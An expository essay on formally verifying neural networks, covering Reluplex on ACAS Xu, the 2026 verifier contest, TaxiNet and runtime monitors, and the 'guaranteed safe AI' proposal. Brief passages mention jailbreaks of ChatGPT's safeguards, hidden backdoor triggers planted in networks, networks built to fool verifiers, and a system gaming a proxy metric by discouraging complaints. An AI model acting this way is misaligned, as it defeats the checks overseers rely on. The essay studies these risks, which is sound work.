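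In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that testing could not settle such questions. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but five 32-bit inputs have up to 2<sup>160</sup> combinations, far more than the division fragment's 2<sup>64</sup>.

### Proving a bound on a two-unit network

The networks contain units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU replaces a negative number by zero and leaves any other number alone, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with two of them:

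> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The method that requires the least computation, interval bounds, passes a range of values through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each ReLU yields something between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same x. To reach 2, y would need x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

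Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

A network of any size becomes an ordinary linear formula once each ReLU is fixed as either passing its number through or outputting zero. Standard methods can then quickly check whether any input breaks the specification. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

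### Why no method is likely to be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues argue that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that could quickly find one whenever one exists would also quickly solve a large class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The argument turns satisfiability, the true-or-false problem that many program verifiers rely on, into a question about a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or c" becomes

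> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

If at least one of the three is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. A formula with n such conditions becomes a network that adds up n results, and the sum can reach n only if some assignment makes every condition true. A fast method for deciding whether the network's output can reach n would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

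Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The test printed in the paper's appendix does not exclude them all, because an input of 0.5 passes. A simple repair is to have the network compute x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and have the specification require the result to be zero. For x from 0 to 1, the result is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The theorem still holds, but a proof assistant would have rejected the printed argument.

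The NP-completeness of network verification is a worst-case result, and practical networks may be much easier to verify. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but satisfiability solvers became fast enough to support HACMS.

### How Reluplex avoids most splits

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy many linear equations and limits at once. Simplex starts with trial values and corrects any that are outside their limits. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would compute from that input.

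Katz and colleagues demonstrate it with equations that describe the two-unit network above. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. All values start at zero. This makes y too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two outputs, the algorithm raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which no ReLU can produce. The algorithm raises the input to 0.5.
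4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which correctly gives an output of 0.

All the values now agree, and the algorithm has found an answer, x = 0.5, without considering any cases separately. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times.

When the algorithm does split, one decision can settle several units. Suppose the question is whether y can exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If the first unit's input is at least zero, then x is too, which means the second unit's input cannot be positive and its output must be 0. The algorithm therefore needs two cases for the two units instead of four. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

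The team also tried five existing general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

### What the team proved, and what failed

The team then tested ten properties. The times in the table are totals for all the networks listed.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
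|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. In two situations with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 |
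| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 each | Proved | 83 |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 |

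The completed runs took about ten days of computing. For property 1, the algorithm made 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a negligible fraction of the possible cases.

For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the team planned to fix it by retraining the network.

The 35 failures of property 2 are harder to interpret. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this acceptable, and they may well be right, since constantly changing advice would also be a problem. But they decided the specification was wrong only after the networks had failed it. The HACMS engineers reached a similar conclusion about one of their properties when AGREE found a counterexample on the helicopter.

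The team also checked robustness. A network is robust at a point x with radius δ if it gives the same advice for every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. At one of five test points, proving this for the same network took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The larger region leaves more units undecided, so there are more cases to consider.

All of these properties concern the advice at one instant. Proving them does not guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move during the next minute. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that analyzed whole encounters using the table version of the system. The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct, just as the quadcopter's proofs did not cover false GPS signals.

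### From days to seconds

Researchers have held an annual contest for neural-network verifiers since 2020, and its tests still include the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The contest turned the ten properties into 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools answered all of them, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The first 45 questions appear to test property 1 on each of the 45 networks. PyRAT, a French tool, settled each of these in less than three seconds, including four that Reluplex could not finish.

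Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors, which can examine many cases at once, and the rest comes from better bounds. Tools such as the winner, α,β-CROWN, put a straight line above and below each ReLU instead of giving it only a highest and lowest value. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds proves that y ≤ 1 without any split, which plain intervals could not do. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the true values build up, so the tools still have to split, but less often.

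These verifiers can also handle much larger networks. The largest in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this classifier. Each property is that the classification stays the same under small changes to the image, in some cases to only one pixel. As with the robustness tests on ACAS Xu, how hard a property is to prove depends on the size of the input region it covers as well as the size of the network.

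Training networks for verification can make them easier to verify, but it does not solve the problem. One such network classified 84 percent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent of them would be classified correctly under any brightness changes of up to 2/255 of the full scale. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent.

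### How far this is from a language model

Language models are transformers, a type of network that combines information from all parts of its input through multiplications and other operations more complicated than a ReLU. The contest's main test of transformers uses two image classifiers with only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

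The contest also includes a text test, which includes recognizing when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The verifiers examine only the small network. Two tools settled all 1,080 properties, of which 662 were false. The counterexamples to those 662 are lists of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

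*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and analyzes GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next word or word fragment stays the same under very small disturbances to the numbers that represent the text. At one size of disturbance, it certified 54 percent of 50 samples with a safety margin of 1.5 times, but some results at that setting were wrong. The researchers raised the margin to 2.0 times, which reduced the certified share to 40 percent, and their tests found no errors at that setting. Because the margin is supported by testing, the result is weaker than a proof.

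Today's large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2. Even a complete proof of this kind would show only that the next word is stable, not that an answer is true or harmless.

### Who checks the verifier?

Most neural-network verifiers lack a small trusted core like those of Isabelle and Lean. They search and then report that a property holds, so a user has to trust the whole program and any commercial solver it calls.

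This trust is sometimes misplaced. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of the errors came from one unfinished tool with a bug in its output, but α,β-CROWN also made one. On the small transformers, the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, though it finished tenth overall and had given wrong answers on ACAS Xu. No other tool could refute these claims, but the test's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have got full marks too.

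The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no errors, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote it in two months. Lean checks the proofs that an AI system writes in it, but the only check on Vibecheck's positive answers is whether other verifiers disagree. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check, a goal that Katz and colleagues named in 2017.

### Retraining changes the object of the proof

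The fault under property 8 has no single location that a programmer could correct. Retraining may adjust any of the network's 13,000 parameters, so developers have to prove again every property they proved for the old version. Retraining may also break a property that used to hold. The developers may have to alternate between training and verification several times, with no guarantee of satisfying all the properties at once.

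Small networks are still fairly easy to reverify. One change to seL4 took people about a year to reverify, but for ACAS Xu they can run the verifier again, with no proof to repair. At 116 seconds per question, a full run of the contest's 186 questions takes at most six hours. Because ACAS Xu is divided into 45 networks, retraining one of them also leaves the proofs about the other 44 intact.

Larger networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN did not resolve 5 percent of 60,000 robustness queries within 1,000 seconds each, even though the six image classifiers tested had been trained to be verifiable. A developer who updates a large network every week might never finish verifying one version before releasing the next. The contest's latest file format allows properties that involve more than one network, which could let engineers prove that a retrained network stays close to the old one. The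 old results would then carry over only where the original proof had left some margin.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, it can represent only every eighth whole number. Consider this network:

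> y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, y equals x whenever x is between 0 and 5, so one can prove that y never exceeds 5. That bound can fail on a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers. An input of 5 gives 100,000,005 inside the ReLU, which rounds to 100,000,008, and subtracting 100 million leaves y = 8.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the danger is practical, even though few real networks have numbers this extreme. They found inputs to a normally trained network that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. They also built networks to make a different verifier give wrong results. A dishonest supplier could use that technique to get a flawed network through an inspection.

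Reluplex has the same weakness, because it calculates with floating-point numbers. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps the program measured its accumulated error and, if this exceeded one millionth, rebuilt its equations from the originals. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness". The ACAS Xu results are therefore strong evidence, but strictly speaking they fall short of the standard that seL4 met.

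Rounding also affects counterexamples. Two computers may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different sums, so an input can break a property on one and satisfy it on the other. The 2026 contest dealt with this by running every counterexample on a fixed version of one program. Its organizers concede that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which answer is correct in borderline cases.

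Jia and Rinard propose modeling the rounding accurately, or at least allowing for the largest error it could cause. PyRAT's developers say their tool does this on ordinary processors. The seL4 team closed a similar gap when it extended its proof from C code to machine instructions. Better tools can therefore solve the problem of floating-point error, with some loss of speed.

### Who paid for the work

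Military funding played a smaller part in the 2017 result than in HACMS. Katz and colleagues acknowledge partial support from Intel and thank a Federal Aviation Administration official for comments. The work is connected to defense through MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works mainly for the Department of Defense and employed one of the researchers who compressed the table. But ACAS X is meant for civil airspace, and its version for manned aircraft was expected to become the international standard for large airliners.

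Defense agencies are more visible in the later work. The 2026 contest report lists support from the Air Force and a DARPA program on assured learning and reasoning, alongside the civilian National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, both companies, paid for the computing. The government money was research funding, as it had been for the Boyer–Moore prover in the 1970s, and did not come from a military buyer who wanted a verified network.

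One of the contest's tests comes from Collins Aerospace, the company that absorbed Rockwell Collins, which had led the HACMS air team. The test consists of three networks that estimate from sensor readings how long an aircraft part will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to stay within a given range as long as the readings stay within theirs. Seven tools answered all 62 of the test's questions. Collins says it needs verification methods to get machine-learning products approved by aviation authorities.

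## TaxiNet: verifying a neural network that works from camera images

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses a camera image to estimate where an aircraft is on a taxiway and which way it is pointing. A controller uses the estimates to keep the aircraft near the center line. The ACAS Xu networks take a few physical quantities as input, but TaxiNet takes pixels, which makes it difficult even to state the requirement.

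### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

Six months after the HACMS helicopter's final demonstration, DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a research program on vehicles with learned components. Safety methods at the time assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, instead sets the goal of "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case during design, then keep checking and updating it while the vehicle operates. DARPA also promised public tools for commercial and military use. The page gives no budget, but SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists SRI's share as $2.02 million.

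In the 18-month first phase, research groups worked with organizations that could supply a vehicle. The table follows DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

| Vehicle | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on the ground | University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT, with Boeing | Went around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured the camera |
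| MRZR off-road vehicle | HRL Laboratories, with the Army's ground vehicle center | Used a verified method to tell ground from obstacles in laser readings |
| Undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, with Northrop Grumman | Inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map, using less time and energy |

Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said important work remained before anyone could deploy these technologies. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists the program's products as a toolbox, a web portal, workshops, publications and a competition for neural-network verifiers. The competition is apparently the annual contest that still uses the ACAS Xu networks. Researchers in any field can use these products, but none is a vehicle approved for service.

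### No formula for a taxiway

Boeing's network has 24 layers and takes a 360-by-200-pixel color image as input (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). It outputs the aircraft's distance from the center line in meters and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line in degrees. The controller uses these values to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

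Boeing's two safety requirements are short and exact. The aircraft must never be more than 8 meters from the center line, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from it. But these requirements concern the aircraft, while the network receives 216,000 numbers that record the colors of pixels. To connect the two, an engineer would want to prove something like this:

> For every image that the camera could take at distance p and angle θ, the network's estimates are close to p and θ.

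Input ranges were enough for ACAS Xu, but they do not work for pixels. A pixel may be bright in sunshine and dark in shadow, so its range would have to include both. If every pixel has such a range, the allowed images include random static, for which no estimate is correct. Narrower ranges would exclude some images of real taxiways. No known formula separates the images a camera could take from the rest.

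Robustness proofs avoid the problem by covering only slight changes to a real image, so they don't cover wet pavement, skid marks or a low sun, which change many pixels substantially.

### Putting an image generator in front of the network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The network they verified is smaller than Boeing's and estimates the same two quantities from a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels.

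The team took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along 200 meters of one runway. They used these to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them apart from the originals. The generator has four inputs: the distance p, the angle θ, and two numbers, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, for everything else that can vary, such as whether a dash of the center line is in view. Because verifiers of the time worked best on simple networks, the team then trained a simpler generator, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to imitate the first one.

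If G is the generator and N the network under test, the combination is

> estimates = N(G(p, θ, z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>))

This is a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and each input has a range. The verifier can therefore treat it much like an ACAS Xu network.

The team also wanted to prove where the aircraft would go, which the ACAS Xu proofs had not covered. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the estimated values of p and θ. An aircraft 4 meters to one side of the line and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of about 3 degrees. At the taxi speed of 5 meters per second, it turns back toward the line at about 3 degrees per second.

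To cover every case, the team divided the possible distances and angles into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that could result from any position in the cell and any allowed z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. The equations of motion then gave all the cells the aircraft might enter next. A cell counts as safe if it is on the runway and no sequence of these moves takes the aircraft off the runway.

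The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts between the edges, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outward, where it probably has no time to turn. For an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and heading within 10 degrees of straight, the set of cells it could occupy shrank over 16 seconds to a small region near the center and then stopped changing, so the aircraft reaches that region and stays there.

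All of this holds only for images the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the difference in pixel brightness between each training image and the nearest image the generator could make. The worst match differed from its original mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

That is a good match, but the comparison covers only one stretch of one simulated runway and does not test the generator in rain or at dusk. A close match is also not enough for a proof, because a neural network can give quite different answers for two nearly identical images. Closing this gap would require proving that the network is robust around every generated image, and the team left combining the two methods to future work.

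The specification also depended on human judgment. At first z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> ranged from −1 to 1. After the first verification runs, the team saw that values near the limits often produced images with visible defects, so they narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This correction was sensible and, by their measure, reduced coverage only slightly. But it means people decided which images to count as runways after seeing what the verifier had found. Another generator they trained seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof with that generator would have been just as valid but would have covered few images containing a dash.

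NASA and the National Science Foundation funded this study, although it addressed the same kind of taxiing problem as DARPA's program.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe better generators in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. These use physical quantities such as lighting in place of z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, so a user can read the guarantee as a range of conditions. Their smallest taxiing model has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen images more accurately than the 2021 team's original generator, which had 2.76 million. They also analyzed a car's emergency braking, using an earlier team's generator of gray images. Of 10,000 starting cells, they proved 6,536 safe and found failures in the rest. All of this work still relies on simulated images, and they acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the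 camera it replaces".

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) takes the opposite approach and generates one fixed image for each position, which removes unrealistic variation that a generator might introduce. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model also removes the real variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify. Their objection seems right for a vehicle that works outdoors, because a proof about one image per position cannot cover changes in the weather.

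### Replacing the camera and the network with measured errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues worked with Boeing's full-size network and did not model images at all. They replaced the camera and the network together with a table of how often the network is wrong. The table comes from 11,108 images for which Boeing knew the aircraft's true position. The team sorted distances into five categories and headings into three. These are the counts for heading:

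| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

At each step, the model draws an estimate at random with these probabilities, the controller chooses to go straight or turn, and the aircraft moves to a new category. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all sequences of steps that end in a violation.

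The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the aircraft is on the center line and pointing straight ahead. A mistaken right turn is most likely to happen when the network estimates the distance correctly (probability 0.842) but estimates that the aircraft is heading left (probability 0.304). Including some rarer combinations, the total probability of a mistaken right turn is 0.266. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right. It turns right again with probability 0.037, and in this coarse model a second right turn takes it past 35 degrees. The probability of both mistakes is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 percent.

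The model checker did the same for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of the model it checks depends only on the number of categories, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would take no longer to check.

The team also tested a check on each image. From a separate set of images, they extracted rules describing internal network values that had accompanied large errors. If the network's values for an image match one of these rules, the system discards the image and takes another. It gives up after ten failures in a row. About 82 percent of the images passed. Among those, the network chose the correct heading category 76 percent of the time, up from 70 percent without the check. In the two-step example, the probability of the double mistake falls from about 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

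The result is a probability, not a proof that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. It depends on the team's assumptions that the images represent what the camera will see in service and that conditions will not change. Rare errors are hard to measure this way. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model assigns that error zero probability. But if the true rate were 1 in 700, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no such errors in that many images. The paper also says that the network never confuses the two sides of the center line, although the paper's own counts include eight images in which it did.

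Another weakness is that the model draws each error independently of the one before, although glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The chance of ten failed checks in a row is about 3 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it could be far higher on a bright afternoon. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and measuring the errors in each. The model can then keep the lighting the same throughout a run. Someone still has to identify each condition that matters and collect enough images of it.

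### Watching the network with a simpler system

Collins Aerospace, a member of the Assured Autonomy team that worked with Boeing, accepted that the network might fail and tried to limit the damage. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that it did so because nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements. Aviation standards require developers to show that software has no unintended functions, which they do partly by tracing each piece of code to a requirement.

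The Collins design surrounds the network with runtime monitors, as the HACMS geofence surrounded the flight software. Three conventional programs estimate the distance from the center line. The first adds up velocity readings from GPS and is the preferred source. The second finds the painted line in the camera image by looking for edges, and takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate. The third uses only acceleration readings and is the last resort. A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and another program then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the estimates time to improve and shortens the braking distance, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

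The engineers used formal specifications to generate the selector and the program that gives the orders, with proofs of correctness. They checked the surrounding design with AGREE and Resolute, the tools the air team had used in HACMS.

To test the system, the researchers deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They ran another network, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but does not give the number of runs. The tests show that the monitor can catch a bad network, but not how often it would miss one. In DARPA's trial on a real aircraft, the program's assurance methods also detected an obscured camera and stopped the aircraft.

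This approach works when the system can measure the danger without the network and a safe fallback exists. Taxiing meets both conditions fairly well, since GPS can measure the distance from the center line and the aircraft can stop. Other dangers are harder to measure. A monitor that warned of people on the taxiway would have to recognize them, which is the kind of task that needs a neural network. Cofer likewise questions whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

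Even in taxiing, the monitor works best when the network is least needed. If GPS is accurate enough to show that the network is wrong, it could probably guide the aircraft itself. If GPS and the painted line are both unavailable, only the acceleration readings remain, and their errors accumulate, so the aircraft would soon have to stop. A constant error of 0.01 meters per second squared puts the estimated position off by 2 meters after 20 seconds and 18 meters after a minute.

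An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a different fallback. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional program each planned a route around another aircraft. A monitor predicted where both routes would lead and chose between them. The tests included an intentionally defective network. Separately, a verifier found an unintended fault in Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

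### How these assumptions differ from those in HACMS

The HACMS proofs also relied on assumptions about the physical world, but mainly about manufactured things such as processors. A processor comes with a written description of what each instruction does, and if the description is wrong, a single correction applies to every copy of the chip. A taxiway has no such description, and its appearance changes with the weather, the season and repainting, so a model of it may be accurate in June and wrong in January.

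The HACMS team did not need to assume anything about which messages would arrive over the radio link, because an exact test separates genuine messages from all others. A genuine image of a taxiway, however, carries no code that proves what it shows, so the software cannot reject every image outside the specification.

The HACMS team isolated the quadcopter's camera software instead of verifying it. TaxiNet's estimates steer the aircraft, so isolating the network would defeat its purpose. The helicopter's geofence is the closer parallel, since it limited the harm a false target from the camera software could do.

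The measured error rates are averages over ordinary images, so they don't show how often the network would fail under attack. An attacker could lay strips of white tape across a taxiway to create an image that the network handles badly. The GPS monitor would detect the resulting drift unless the attacker also sent a false GPS signal.

In 2023 Cofer suggested that neural networks could be approved for even the most critical aviation functions if they had a few well-defined numerical inputs, and he explicitly excluded images. Boeing has kept working on the harder case of image inputs. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick reports demonstrations of the company's taxiing system in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which is trying to establish what regulators should require of such a network.

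## Guarantees for general-purpose AI: proposals and objections

To prove where a camera-guided aircraft would go, researchers had to model what the camera could see along one stretch of runway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people, and names the approach "guaranteed safe AI". Seventeen people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex.

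### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or sets a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

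The 2021 taxiing study had all three components on a small scale. Its world model was the image generator and the equations of motion, its specification was that the aircraft stays on the runway, and a neural-network verifier produced the proof.

The proof can be about the AI's individual outputs rather than its parameters. In one version of the scheme, the AI proposes a plan, a design or a program, and nothing happens until the verifier approves it. The AI can then remain a black box, as a language model does when Lean checks its proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a runtime monitor that compares the world model with what happens, and a simpler backup system that takes over if the two don't match.

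They grade each of the three parts on a scale. The verifier scale runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Improvised testing is at level 1, and a strong guarantee starts at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the possible behavior it has not yet covered. seL4's proof would count as level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure but not a readable proof.

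Their case against relying on tests resembles Roger Schell's in the 1970s. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT's safeguards, and users got around them within a day of its release. A developer can also plant a hidden trigger in a network, which is practically impossible to find without already knowing it. Testing is weaker than they suggest even in their favorable example, a car that drives a million miles without a driver's intervention. They write that such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that averages three failures per million miles would still pass that test about one time in 20.

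A proof about the world is only as good as the world model, and they give a formula for the effect. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

For 1,000 steps, the formula gives 99.9 percent if ε = 0.000001 but only 37 percent if ε = 0.001. The formula is correct, but using it requires knowing ε. The TaxiNet team could estimate error rates from thousands of images with known positions. Nobody has a comparable sample of the situations in which a general-purpose AI might cause a disaster, and an attacker would look for the steps where the model is wrong.

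### Harm has no agreed definition

Critics object that the most important specifications cannot be written, and Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what that person does with it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Joseph Halpern, a coauthor, has worked on formal definitions of causation and harm, but none is ready for a verifier to apply to a chatbot.

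A developer could use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a system that optimizes a substitute may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted, for instance by discouraging users from complaining. A developer could also learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data of this kind usually fits several sets of preferences, and the learned specification is typically a network nobody can interpret. The specification is the part that people have to read and trust, so an uninterpretable one would undermine the proof.

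The paper's own examples show how much the difficulty varies.

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust, a memory-safe language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw | The permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accept useful ones | How molecular structure relates to disease |
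| Diagnose patients | Diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment | The human body and its environment |
| Stabilize the climate | Keep the climate stable and ecosystems healthy | The climate under different interventions |

A verifier could almost use the first row now, because "does the same as the old program" has an exact meaning for many programs. The other three rows are goals that still need specifications.

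Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem is not unique to theirs. This is true of training, which usually optimizes a number. But a company can test a chatbot, notice that it is giving dangerous advice and withdraw it without defining harm. Companies can already do this, though it gives weaker assurance than a formal guarantee would.

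They also say written specifications are useful because regulators and the public can read them and object. For example, outsiders can dispute the HACMS team's assumption that an authorized user may order a crash, because the team wrote it down.

### How closely can anyone model the world?

DNA screening has become the standard test case for the second objection. To prove that a new sequence is harmless, a verifier would need to predict its effect on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last weeks.

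The model would also need data about the particular body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a complete brain at that level of detail would need about 1.4 million petabytes. The map also contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, likens the biology needed for such guarantees to a thousand years of progress. Even the function of much human RNA is unknown.

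Some supporters answer that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life. In principle, engineers could derive their models from those laws, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank such models near the top of their scale. But physicists use different approximations for fluids, semiconductors and optical fibers, and often choose them based on experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of the cells exposed to it.

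They also reply that the AI systems that worry them most are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible.

This argument is inconclusive for two reasons. An AI's ability to predict may exist only as a black box in its parameters, and black-box models rank near the bottom of the proponents' own scale for world models. A guarantee also has to cover every plan a dangerous AI might try, although the AI needs only one that works.

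People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, instead of predicting what people will do, a world model could allow a range of human behavior and require safety in every case, much as seL4's proof allows user programs to do anything within their memory. However, if the range is wide, it may be impossible to prove anything useful. For example, a car that must be safe whatever pedestrians do could hardly drive down a street with a sidewalk, because someone could step in front of it at any moment.

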